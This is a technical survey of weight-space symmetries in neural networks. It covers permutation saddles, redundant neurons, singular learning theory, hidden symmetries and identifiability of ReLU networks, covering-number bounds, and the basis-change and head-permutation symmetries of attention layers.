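Two minima that differ by a swap of two neurons can also be connected through a point where those neurons are copies of each other. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019), in *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles*, built such a path. They moved the incoming weights of the two neurons together in small steps, retraining all the other weights after each step. Once the incoming weights matched, they shifted the outgoing weights until they were equal too. At this "permutation point" the neurons are interchangeable, so retracing the path with their labels exchanged leads to the other minimum.

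A permutation point is a critical point on a plateau with at least as many flat dimensions as the next layer has neurons. From there one can reach every other ordering of the layer at constant loss, because moving one copy's outgoing weights to the other copy leaves a spare neuron. If we count only the permutation points that compute one given function of the network with n − 1 neurons, a layer of n neurons has (n − 1)/2 times as many permutation points as equivalent minima. For n = 3, there are six of each.

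Brea and colleagues followed such paths in small networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits, with 10 to 25 neurons in each of two hidden layers. In most cases the loss rose all the way to the permutation point, which makes that point a saddle. The loss rose less in wider networks, and training accuracy fell only slightly. They had chosen pairs of neurons that were already similar, which tends to keep the loss at the permutation point low.

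At a permutation point, n neurons compute a function that n − 1 neurons could also compute. If n − 1 neurons already fit the data perfectly, the loss need not rise along the path between the minima. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a theorem. If the smallest network that reaches zero loss has r neurons in its hidden layer and only one solution up to reordering, it has r! isolated minima. Adding one neuron joins them all into a single connected set, and in a deep network, adding one neuron to each hidden layer does the same.

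The set consists of flat pieces, which we can count by hand for r = 2. Call the two useful neurons A and B, and write "–" for an idle one. Three positions can hold A, B and – in six orders, and they can hold A and B with one of them duplicated in six more, which makes 12 pieces. Each piece touches two others, and together they form a ring:

AB–, ABA, –BA, BBA, B–A, BAA, BA–, BAB, –AB, AAB, A–B, ABB, and back to AB–.

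Halfway round, A and B have changed places. For r = 3 and four positions, Şimşek and colleagues count 60 pieces, 24 with an idle neuron and 36 with a copy. These counts apply to networks with no output bias and a smooth activation that has no sign-flip symmetry. Tanh networks have more pieces, and ReLU is excluded because of its rescaling symmetry.

They also counted the flat pieces made of critical points that come from smaller networks with nonzero loss. These pieces outnumber those of the zero-loss set when the network has only a few spare neurons, and are outnumbered by them when it has very many. This matches an experiment on data generated by a network with four hidden neurons, in which networks with five reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starts, while networks with 45 reached it consistently. However, the number of pieces does not determine how likely training is to end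 near one, and width also affects training in other ways.

### Testing equivalence when neurons are redundant

The older canonical forms, which flip and sort neurons, can give different results for two equivalent settings if these are reducible. Farrugia-Roberts added a stage that removes redundancy first. Take three neurons with weights (a, b, c) equal to (1, 2, 1), (−2, −2, −1) and (4, 0, 0.5), and output bias −4 tanh(0.5). The algorithm has three stages:

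1. Reduce. The third neuron is constant, so its contribution 4 tanh(0.5) goes into the output bias, which becomes 0. The second neuron has the opposite incoming weight and bias to the first, so the first takes over its work with outgoing weight 1 − (−2) = 3. The algorithm sets all weights of the second and third neurons to zero.
2. Negate. Any remaining neuron with a negative incoming weight has its three weights negated. Here there is none, but if stage 1 had kept the second neuron and not the first, it would have left (−3, −2, −1), which this stage turns into (3, 2, 1).
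3. Sort. The neurons go in order of decreasing incoming weight, with the bias breaking ties.

The result is (3, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) with output bias 0. No stage changes the function, so two settings with the same result are equivalent. Conversely, equivalent settings give the same result. Stage 1 reduces each to an irreducible network, and by Sussmann's theorem these networks can differ only by swaps and flips, which the other two stages remove. The test requires exact equality, so a neuron with incoming weight 2.000001 would not count as a copy of one with weight 2.

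Running the algorithm gradually, with weights sliding to their new values, gives a path of straight segments from any reducible setting to its canonical form. Any two equivalent reducible settings are therefore connected. The detour through the canonical form can be long, but Farrugia-Roberts proves that seven segments suffice if the function needs at most half of the available neurons:

1. Move all outgoing weight off the redundant neurons.
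2. Give idle neurons the incoming weights and biases of the useful neurons whose places the target setting also uses.
3. Hand the outgoing weights over to these stand-ins.
4. Prepare the incoming weights and biases of the neurons that are useful in the target setting.
5. Hand the outgoing weights over to them.
6. Give the neurons that are now idle the incoming weights and biases they have in the target.
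7. Spread the outgoing weights as the target requires.

The condition ensures there are enough idle neurons to act as stand-ins, so all the moves in a segment can happen at once. The bound does not depend on the number of neurons. With fewer spare neurons, the handovers may have to happen one after another, as they do in the ring of 12 pieces.

### Does training reach such weights?

Farrugia-Roberts suspects that training favours reducible weights because they are simpler, and adds that weights close to reducible ones also have nearly flat directions. Şimşek and colleagues studied a case where perfect solutions must be reducible. They trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons on data generated by a network with four, and all of them reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶. Each of the 500 neurons was either a copy of one of the original four or belonged to a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. According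 to their theory, every perfect solution has this form if there is enough data and the activation is suitable. A small network can rarely fit real data exactly, though.

Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. Şimşek and colleagues prove that under gradient flow, the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, neurons that start out different can approach each other but never become identical in finite time.

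Noise can drive neurons together. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, point out that the random error in the gradient from using small batches of data pushes two neurons apart or together in proportion to the distance between them. Repeated pushes of this kind tend to shrink the distance, since a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of it. In two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights, and higher learning rates typically left fewer distinct neurons. The effect of batch size was less regular, although in the theory batch size matters only through its ratio to the learning rate.

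Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, may have a similar effect. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) follows a ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons on a toy problem. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, but the neurons' directions were still converging at a roughly exponential rate after epoch 16,000. Two ReLU neurons with the same direction are redundant because rescaling can make them identical. According to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), how much neurons cluster in this way depends on the hyperparameters and the optimization method.

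The best evidence against exact copies comes from *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks of one to five hidden neurons on all the data at once, without gradient noise. Between 10% and 30% of the runs ended with duplicated neurons when the neurons had no biases, but almost none did when the neurons had biases.

In a further 4,420 networks, all with biases, they often found pairs of neurons that only resemble duplicates. The incoming weights of the two neurons converge while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. For example, 50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x) outputs about 0.42 at x = 1, but merging the two neurons would give zero because their outgoing weights cancel. The pair approximates x times the derivative of tanh, a function that no single tanh neuron computes. Similar incoming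 weights alone are therefore poor evidence of redundancy. The clusters in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are more convincing because their outgoing weights matched as well. Martinelli and colleagues expect these diverging pairs in large models too, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

### Degenerate Fisher information and singular learning theory

The Fisher information matrix measures how well data can distinguish nearby weight settings. For a network trained with squared error, each entry is the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to two weights. If two neurons are copies, the derivatives with respect to their outgoing weights are equal, so the matrix has two equal rows and is singular. An idle neuron gives rows of zeros, and a constant neuron's outgoing weight gives a row proportional to the output bias's row. Fukumizu and Amari cite Fukumizu's earlier proof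 that, for tanh networks with one hidden layer and one output, the matrix is singular exactly when the weights are reducible.

Classical statistics assumes that the Fisher information matrix is invertible. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory drops this assumption and describes a minimum by its learning coefficient λ. The volume of weight space in which the loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. If the loss near the minimum is shaped like an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ is d/2, so an irreducible network with two tanh neurons and seven weights has λ = 3.5.

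If the true function is 3 tanh(2x + 1), the same network has a smaller coefficient. At a typical setting with an idle neuron, two of the seven directions are flat and the other five contribute ½ each, which gives 2.5. At two copies with nonzero outgoing weights, the Fisher matrix has rank 4, so it is zero along three of the seven directions, but only one of those is truly flat. Along the other two, the copies move apart and the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance, so each contributes ¼. Adding ½ for each of the remaining four directions again gives 2.5, whereas half the rank would give only 2.

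Continuous weight symmetries lower the learning coefficient λ because they reduce the number of directions in which the loss can change. Swaps and sign flips don't lower it, since they only produce more copies of the same minimum. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) proves that, for networks with polynomial activations, λ at certain non-degenerate points is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group.

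Bayesian learning weights all parameter settings by how well they explain the data, and among solutions that fit equally well it favours those with smaller λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the difference in free energy (the negative logarithm of a solution's total weight) between two such solutions as approximately the difference in λ times log n, for n training examples. With a thousand examples, a solution with λ = 2.5 is favoured over a less degenerate one with λ = 3.5 by about a thousand to one, up to a constant factor.

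Researchers can estimate a local version of λ in trained networks. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), such estimates have captured differences in complexity caused by the choice of training method. But an estimate combines every source of degeneracy, so a low value does not necessarily mean that neurons are redundant. Gradient descent also differs from Bayesian sampling, and whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects is a central open question, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026).

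## Proofs for ReLU networks, and the symmetries they leave out

If two weight settings of a tanh network have no redundant neurons and compute the same function, they differ only by neuron swaps and sign flips. In a ReLU network, every hidden neuron adds a continuous symmetry, and networks with two or more hidden layers also have whole regions of weight space where other weight changes preserve the function.

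### One free scale per hidden neuron

Rescaling works because relu(cz) = c relu(z) for any positive c: for positive z both sides equal cz, and otherwise both are 0. For a hidden neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v, which receives the vector x from the layer before, this gives

(v/c) relu(cw·x + cb) = (v/c) c relu(w·x + b) = v relu(w·x + b),

so the next layer receives the same numbers as before. Each hidden neuron has its own c. At a setting with no zero weights, H hidden neurons therefore give an H-dimensional set of equivalent settings, and the functional dimension of a network with S weights and biases is at most S − H. With ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output, S is 231 and H is 20, which leaves at most 211.

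Convolutional networks have one free scale per channel, because a channel applies the same filter at every position of the image. The output channels of a residual block have no free scale of their own, because the shortcut adds the block's input to its output, so both must keep the same scale.

### Creases in place of poles

The proofs for tanh identify each neuron by its poles. ReLU has no poles, because it consists of two straight pieces and does not extend to an analytic function of a complex input. A ReLU network's values on a short interval also don't determine its values elsewhere. For example, 3 relu(2x + 1) − relu(x) equals 5x + 3 for all positive x, and so do infinitely many other networks. The distinguishing feature of a ReLU neuron is its crease, the set of inputs where its total input is zero and the function changes slope.

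The function 3 relu(2x + 1) − relu(x) has slope 0 up to x = −0.5, slope 6 from there to x = 0, and slope 5 afterwards. A neuron a relu(bx + c) changes the slope by a|b| at x = −c/b. Any two-neuron network that computes this function must therefore have one neuron with −c/b = −0.5 and a|b| = 6, and another with −c/b = 0 and a|b| = −1. Rescaling a neuron changes neither −c/b nor a|b|.

The sign of b is still undetermined, because a crease is the same whichever side the neuron is active on. But relu(−z) = relu(z) − z, so reversing a neuron also adds a linear function to the output. Reversing the first neuron changes the slope everywhere by −6, reversing the second changes it by +1, and reversing both changes it by −5. None of these is zero, and the output bias cannot change the slope, so the only remaining symmetries are swapping the two neurons and rescaling them. In relu(x + 1) − relu(x),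 the two slope changes cancel, which explains the hidden symmetry in the first section.

Ramakrishnan proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, such reversals are the only equivalences besides swaps, rescalings and the obvious effects of redundant neurons. According to Gegenfurtner and colleagues, Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu had already shown in *Notes on the symmetries of 2-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) that generic weights have no such extra equivalences.

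With a second hidden layer, creases can bend. Take a network with inputs x and y that computes

relu(2 relu(x) + relu(y) − 1).

The creases of the two first-layer neurons are the lines x = 0 and y = 0. The crease of the second-layer neuron comes in from the left along y = 1, bends at (0, 1), runs straight to (0.5, 0), bends again and continues downwards along x = 0.5. Both bends lie on first-layer creases, because one of the second-layer neuron's inputs switches on or off there.

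At (0, 1), the gradient of the second neuron's total input changes from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The difference, (2, 0), is the connecting weight 2 times the first neuron's incoming weights (1, 0). So we can tell from the crossing which neuron comes first, because its crease stays straight, and once we fix that neuron's scale, the size of the bend gives the weight between them.

### What each theorem assumes

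David Rolnick and Konrad Kording turned this geometry into an algorithm in *Reverse-engineering deep ReLU networks* (2020). The algorithm requires each neuron's crease to cross the creases of all neurons in the adjacent layers, and these crossings to be visible in the output. In the same year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert showed in *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks* that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before it has some identifiable weight settings.

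Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, recover the layers one at a time, starting from the input. They assume that:

- the weight matrix of each hidden layer has full row rank, so no hidden layer is wider than the layer before it;
- each neuron's crease passes through the interior of the set of inputs on which we know the function, or of that set's image in the layer before;
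- the later layers pass the change of slope at each crease on to the output;
- the creases of later layers never line up into a complete straight hyperplane, which one could mistake for the crease of an earlier neuron.

They illustrate what can go wrong with a single neuron. On inputs of at least 1, relu(x + a) − a equals x for every positive a. The crease lies at −a, outside the inputs, so a can't be recovered from the outputs. Their theorem also requires a set of inputs with an interior, which a finite training set doesn't have. For finite sets, they cite Pierre Stock and Rémi Gribonval, who found conditions under which a well-chosen finite set of inputs can distinguish a weight setting from others close to it, up to rescaling.

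These theorems differ in which rival weights they exclude. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that Rolnick and Kording's argument only compares networks that all satisfy its crossing condition, and that it leaves open on which side of its crease each neuron in the last hidden layer is active. Ramakrishnan found an example where this matters:

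relu(x + y − 2) + relu(−x − 1) + relu(−y − 1) − 6 = relu(−x − y + 2) + relu(x + 1) + relu(y + 1) − 10.

Every neuron on the right is the reverse of one on the left. The network satisfies all the conditions of a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, which implies that only swaps and rescalings should preserve its function. The paper relied on this lemma to prove its main theorem, which states that if no hidden layer is narrower than the input, a positive-measure set of weights has no hidden symmetry.

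A stronger form of the theorem still holds. The example works only because the three incoming weight vectors, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), sum to zero, and Grillo and Montúfar count such exact cancellations as non-generic. They prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that are identifiable among all weights, including non-generic ones. The largest functional dimension of such an architecture is therefore exactly S − H, or 211 in the example above.

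| Theorem | Widths | Inputs | Identifiable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petzka and colleagues | one hidden layer | all | generic weights |
| Rolnick and Kording | any | all | those whose creases cross as required, among themselves |
| Phuong and Lampert | never increasing, at least 2 | a bounded open set | some weights, among generic ones |
| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | never increasing | a set with an interior | those that meet the four conditions, among themselves |
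| Grillo and Montúfar | at least 2 | all | an open set, among all weights |

As with tanh, identifiable weights can still be hard to recover. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that some sequences of networks compute functions that shrink to zero, even though the weights of any network computing those functions grow without limit.

### Where the functional dimension drops

An open set of identifiable weights may be small. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, showed that the functional dimension varies across weight space. Their example has one input, two hidden neurons and a further ReLU on the output, so there are seven weights. Two settings of the kind they describe are

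relu(relu(x + 1) + relu(x − 1) + 1) and relu(−relu(−x − 1) + relu(x − 1) − 1).

The first function has bends at −1 and 1, slopes of 1 and 2, and a height of 1 on the far left. Small weight changes can alter these five numbers independently, so the functional dimension is 5, the maximum for seven weights and two hidden neurons. The second function is relu(x − 2), because the output ReLU cuts off everything the first hidden neuron contributes. Small weight changes can alter only the position of the bend and the slope after it, so the functional dimension is 2, and the nearby weight settings that give the same function form a five-dimensional set. The first neuron's contribution stays cut off under small weight changes, so the functional dimension is 2 throughout a whole region of weight space.

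The rank also depends on the data. With N training examples and one output, at most N independent directions in weight space change the network's outputs on those examples, however many weights it has.

*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* lists four mechanisms that produce hidden symmetries. They are easy to see in small examples, where u and v stand for the outputs of first-layer neurons and so are never negative:

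- A neuron never becomes active. For example, relu(−u − v − 1) is always 0, and stays 0 after small changes to its weights.
- Two neurons in adjacent layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. For instance, relu(w relu(−x) + relu(x) − 1) is the same function for every w ≤ 0.
- A later layer flattens a feature that an earlier layer produced.
- The earlier layers' outputs lie on a line or plane. If u = relu(x) and v = relu(x + 1), then v = u + 1 for all positive x, and relu(u + v − 5) is the same function as relu(2u − 4).

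The third mechanism appears if we change one sign in the network with the bent crease:

relu(2 relu(x) − relu(y) − 1).

This function is zero unless x is greater than 0.5, so the crease at x = 0 is invisible and can therefore move. Replacing relu(x) with relu(x + t) and the bias −1 with −1 − 2t leaves the function unchanged for any t ≥ −0.5. Because the second layer has only one neuron here, the hidden crease can also tilt. For example, relu(relu(2x − y) − relu(−y) − 1) is the same function with the crease along y = 2x.

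Both first-layer neurons are needed, since a single one could respond to only one direction in the plane. Sussmann's theorem rules this situation out for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Grillo and Montúfar construct open sets of ReLU weights that have continuous hidden symmetries even though no smaller network of the same depth computes the same function.

For networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out all the equivalences between generic settings. Whether a setting has hidden symmetries depends only on the signs of the second layer's weights and biases. It has them if and only if:

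- some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never becomes active; or
- some second-layer neuron has only positive ones, so it is always active and acts as a linear function; or
- one first-layer neuron has positive weights to every second-layer neuron, and all the other weights and biases of the second layer are negative, which hides its crease.

They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two generic parameter settings of such a network are equivalent. For deeper networks, checking each pair of neighbouring layers is not enough to establish identifiability. They construct a network in which the first and second layers together are identifiable, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not.

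*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) treats ReLU networks of any depth. It confirms that changes within single layers cannot account for all equivalences, because some symmetries span at least three layers. It also resolves the question of a complete set of symmetries. Łukasiewicz logic has truth values between 0 and 1, and a ReLU network can compute its operations, such as min(1, p + q).

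None of these extra equivalences extends to a smooth rule for all of weight space. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* proves that any quasianalytic map (a slightly broader class than analytic maps) that preserves the network's function at every setting of the weights consists of a fixed reordering of neurons and positive rescalings, whose factors may depend on the weights. Chen and colleagues proved the corresponding result for analytic maps on tanh networks in 1993. The ReLU result also covers convolutional and residual networks. It does not rule out hidden symmetries, because they exist only in parts of weight space.

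### Positive measure is not almost all

Proving that a positive-measure set of weights has no hidden symmetries guarantees only that randomly drawn weights have some chance of having none. Proving it for almost all weights would make that chance 100%, but this is impossible for ordinary networks with two or more hidden layers, because a second-layer neuron creates a hidden symmetry whenever its incoming weights and bias are all negative. If a neuron has n incoming weights and each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability, this happens with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

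The sign conditions of Gegenfurtner and colleagues show how much the identifiable share of weight space can vary between architectures. With two inputs, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second, four of the eight sign patterns give hidden symmetries, so exactly half of weight space is identifiable. With ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, they bound the share between 99.0% and 99.5%.

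Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick measured something similar in deeper networks for *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*. For each architecture they drew 5,000 random weight settings from a standard initialization and estimated the functional dimension from the network's derivatives at random inputs. They used 100 times as many inputs as the largest possible dimension. The share of settings with full functional dimension was:

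| Inputs and width of each hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The share of networks with full dimension falls sharply with depth. It rises with width only when the input dimension grows too. With the input fixed at five dimensions, wider hidden layers made full dimension slightly less likely. The suggested reason is that creases are more likely to cross in higher-dimensional input spaces.

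The gap between two and three hidden layers is surprisingly large. The sign conditions also apply to this initialization, and for two hidden layers of 15 neurons they give more than 99.9%, compared with the measured 66% for three. Part of the gap could come from the method, since the estimate is too low when random inputs miss a small region where a weight matters. However, changing the number of inputs did not alter the conclusions. The percentages could also overstate how many networks lack hidden symmetries, because full functional dimension excludes only continuous ones. A network could have full functional dimension and still have an equivalent setting far away, as in Ramakrishnan's example. All of these networks were untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about trained networks.

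### What the count is worth in statistics

The more functions a network can represent, the more data it may take to single out the right one. Statisticians measure the size of a class of functions by its covering number, the smallest number of functions in the class such that every function in the class is within ε of one of them at every input. For a network with S weights, where the weights and inputs are bounded, laying a fine grid over the weights gives an upper bound on the covering number that grows like 1/ε^S as ε shrinks.

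Such a grid counts the same function many times. Guohao Shen (2024) used this to divide the bound by G, the number of ways to reorder the neurons within their layers. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* removes the rescalings as well, which gives

covering number ≤ (C/G) × (1/ε)^(S − H),

where C depends on the architecture and on the bounds on the weights and inputs. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that no other symmetry can reduce it further. The factor 1/G also appears in the lower bound for one hidden layer. For deeper networks the proof requires almost all non-degenerate weights to be identifiable among themselves, and which deep architectures satisfy this is still an open question.

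For one hidden layer of 128 neurons, accounting for the reordering of neurons divides the bound by 128!, or about 10²¹⁵. The exponent also falls, which at ε = 0.01 divides the bound by another 10²⁵⁶. If the network has a single input, the exponent falls by a third, from 385 to 257.

These factors tighten statistical error bounds only slightly, because the bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number. In a deep network with 1,000 neurons per layer and ε = 0.01, rescaling and reordering each remove only about 0.1% of the logarithm's leading term. Neither changes how fast the error bound falls as the number of training examples n grows. The reduced count S − H does, however, determine a lower limit on error in regression with Gaussian noise of variance s². For large n, no estimation method can guarantee an average squared error smaller than about s²(S − H)/n over all the functions the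 network can represent.

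## Proofs for attention layers

For almost every setting of its weights, an attention layer has no hidden symmetries. In deep ReLU networks, by contrast, whole regions of weight space have them. But attention's known symmetries are much larger, because each head allows a free choice of two invertible matrices. For a layer the size of those in the smallest GPT-2 model, the weight settings equivalent to a given one form a set with nearly 100,000 dimensions.

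### What an attention head computes

A Transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of D numbers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has h heads that work in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. W_Q and W_K are D × d_k, W_V is D × d_v, and W_O is d_v × D.

Write the tokens as row vectors x₁, …, x_L. A head computes its output for token i in four steps:

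1. Multiply x_i by W_Q to get a query, and every token x_j by W_K to get a key.
2. Take the inner product of the query with each key. This gives one score per token.
3. Apply softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, to get positive weights p_ij that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
4. Average the values x_jW_V with these weights, and multiply the result by W_O.

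The layer adds up the outputs of its heads. Real models also divide the scores by √d_k, a fixed number that makes no difference to the symmetries. In formulas,

score of j for i = x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ, and output for i = Σⱼ p_ij x_j W_V W_O.

A head's function depends on its four matrices only through the query-key product A = W_QW_Kᵀ and the value-output product B = W_VW_O. Both products are D-by-D matrices, but A has rank at most d_k and B has rank at most d_v.

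### Changing the basis and reordering the heads

Suppose a query is (3, 1) and a key is (2, 5), so that the score is 11. Add the query's second number to its first, and subtract the key's first number from its second. The query is now (4, 1), the key is (2, 3), and the score is still 11. The same trick works with any invertible d_k-by-d_k matrix M. Replace W_Q by W_QM and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, and the query-key product becomes

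W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Similarly, replacing W_V by W_V N and W_O by N⁻¹ W_O preserves the value-output product for any invertible d_v-by-d_v matrix N. Each head thus has the symmetry groups GL(d_k) and GL(d_v). Since the layer sums the outputs of its heads, permuting the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

A single query coordinate has no meaning of its own, like a hidden neuron of the linear network in the first section. The scores, the attention weights and the two products do not depend on the choice of M and N.

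Papers disagree on how to write the combined group. If we double the queries and halve the keys of the head in position 1 and then swap it with the head in position 2, the rescaled head ends up in position 2. If we swap first and then rescale position 1, the other head is rescaled. The order matters, so the group is a semidirect product, in which a permutation also moves the matrices M and N from head to head. In a direct product, the order would make no difference. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) describes the group as a direct product, as do some of the papers discussed below. This error does not affect the theorems about which weight settings are equivalent, because both notations describe the same set of weight changes, but it would matter in a program that combines several changes into one.

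*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports an exhaustive check of all 40,320 orderings of the eight coordinates in a layer with two heads of width four. Exactly 1,152 preserved the output to within 10⁻⁹, and these were the ones that kept each head's coordinates together. This number is 24 × 24 × 2, since each head's coordinates can be ordered in 24 ways and the heads in two. A direct product of the same groups would also have 1,152 elements, so the count alone cannot show whether the symmetry group is a direct product.

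### Why equal functions have equal products

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that the list of symmetries is complete, a result they needed to design a metanetwork for Transformers. Suppose two attention layers with h heads compute the same function on sequences of every length. If every query-key product has rank d_k, every value-output product has rank d_v, and no two heads in the same layer have the same query-key product, then reordering the heads and changing their bases turns one layer into the other.

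The main step is to show that heads are linearly independent. If the outputs of heads with pairwise different query-key products sum to zero on every input, then all their value-output products are zero.

The proof uses a sequence that consists of one token x and L copies of another token y, and looks only at the output for x. A head with products A and B gives the copies of y a total weight of

w = L / (eˢ + L), where s = xA(x − y)ᵀ,

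and so its output is xB − w(x − y)B. Now suppose that the outputs of all heads add up to zero for every x and y. In the special case y = x, this gives x ΣBᵢ = 0 for every x, so the matrices Bᵢ add up to zero. The terms xBᵢ therefore cancel, and what remains is

Σᵢ wᵢ (x − y)Bᵢ = 0.

Next, fix x and a direction v, and let x − y be tv for a variable number t. The exponent s of head i becomes aᵢt, with aᵢ = xAᵢvᵀ. Because the matrices Aᵢ are all different, the numbers aᵢ are all different for almost every choice of x and v. The equation is now

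Σᵢ L / (e^(aᵢt) + L) · vBᵢ = 0 for all t.

Tran and colleagues show by induction on the number of heads that, for a suitable L, the functions of t in this sum are linearly independent. Each vBᵢ must then be zero. Since this holds for an open set of directions v, every Bᵢ is zero.

A shorter way to finish is to use poles, as in the tanh proofs. As a function of complex t, 1/(e^(at) + L) has its poles on the vertical line with real part (log L)/a. If L is at least 2, different values of a give different lines, so one head's poles cannot cancel another's. (If a is zero, the function is constant and has no poles, and its coefficient must be zero once all the others are.) *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* (Henry, 2026) also uses complex analysis for softmax attention.

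If L is 1, log L is zero and all the lines coincide. This is a real exception, because sequences of two tokens do not determine the products. For example, if two heads have the same B and their query-key products are A and −A, the weight one head gives to y equals the weight the other gives to x, so together they output (x + y)B for any matrix A. With a third token, the dependence on A no longer cancels. Tran and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring equality for all sequence lengths, and Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-Offs When Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-Head Self-Attention*, assume at least three tokens in a related theorem.

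The completeness theorem now follows. If two layers compute the same function, their difference is a sum of 2h heads that is always zero. We merge the heads that have equal query-key products A by adding their value-output products B. By linear independence, every merged value-output product is zero. Within one layer, no two heads have the same A and no head has B = 0, so each head must cancel against a head of the other layer with the same A and B.

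The last step is to recover the four matrices from the two products. Because A has rank d_k, its columns span the same d_k-dimensional space as the columns of W_Q. The other layer has the same A, so the columns of its query matrix also span this space. Its query matrix therefore equals W_QM for some invertible M, and its key matrix must be W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ. The same reasoning gives N for the value and output matrices.

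The argument also works for language models with a causal mask, which keeps tokens from attending to later ones. If we put x at the end of the sequence, it can attend to every other token, and its output is the same as before.

### Heads that share a query-key product

The theorem's conditions hold for generic weights if d_k and d_v are at most D, but trained weights may not be generic.

If two heads have the same query-key product, they compute the same attention weights, and only the sum of their value-output products affects the function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses this to split one head into two. Both new heads keep the query-key product and receive fractions α and 1 − α of the value-output product. Any α gives the same function, so the equivalent settings form a line, as they do for two copies of a tanh neuron. A head with a value-output product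 of zero corresponds to an idle neuron, and its query-key product can be anything.

Ông and Bökman trained one attention layer with 32 heads to add numbers modulo 15 and found that some heads nearly shared query-key products. Three heads clustered around one product, and another 18 formed nine pairs. The value-output products of individual heads looked irregular, but the sums within each cluster, together with the products of the unclustered heads, formed the regular 15-sided pattern that their theory predicts. Interpreting the heads one at a time would have missed this pattern. However, the training included a penalty that pushed the layer towards such patterns, so the experiment does not indicate how often heads in ordinary language models share a query-key product.

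### The same group as a gauge group

In physics, a gauge symmetry is a redundancy in the description of a system, such as the freedom to choose where a potential is zero. Van Nierop (2024) applied the term to Transformers in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*. In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) use it for the group of basis changes and head permutations, which they correctly write as a semidirect product and prove to be maximal.

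They assume that the weight matrices have full column rank and that a condition they call "head-wise attention controllability" holds. This condition has to exclude heads with equal query-key products, since the claim is false for them. The proof has three main steps:

- They find all infinitesimal symmetries, meaning directions in which the weights can start to move without changing the function. If M is the identity plus a tiny multiple of a matrix X, then W_Q moves in the direction W_QX and W_K in the direction −W_KXᵀ. Every d_k-by-d_k matrix X gives such a direction, as does every d_v-by-d_v matrix for the values and outputs, and there are no others.
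- They show that two equivalent weight settings must have the same attention weights, up to the order of the heads. Infinitesimal symmetries alone could not establish this, because a distant weight setting might compute the same function without any path of equivalent settings leading to it.
- They show that the query-key change and the value-output change are independent, so altering one product can never make up for altering the other.

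For attention without rotary position embedding, this is the same result that Tran and colleagues posted in October 2024 and published at ICLR in 2025. Wang and Wang presented theirs at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, and the proceedings followed in 2026. Tran and colleagues' conditions are also easier to check, because they concern only the ranks of the products and whether any two products are equal. Wang and Wang mainly add the treatment of rotary embeddings and of whole models.

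They also tested trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while transformations outside it caused large errors. They take this as support for maximality. But the algebra already guarantees that transformations from the group preserve the function, so the first result only confirms that the code is correct. The second result covers only the transformations they tried. An unknown symmetry would be a special change to the weights, and testing other changes would not reveal it by chance. The check of 40,320 orders has the same limit, because it covered every permutation but no other kind of change.

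A rank computation like the one Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick ran on ReLU networks could rule out further continuous symmetries in an attention layer. It would do so at the tested weights if the layer's functional dimension there equaled the number of weights minus the dimension of the group. Because attention is an analytic function of its weights, the result would extend to almost all other weights. Proofs are still necessary because the computation would not exclude distant weight settings that compute the same function.

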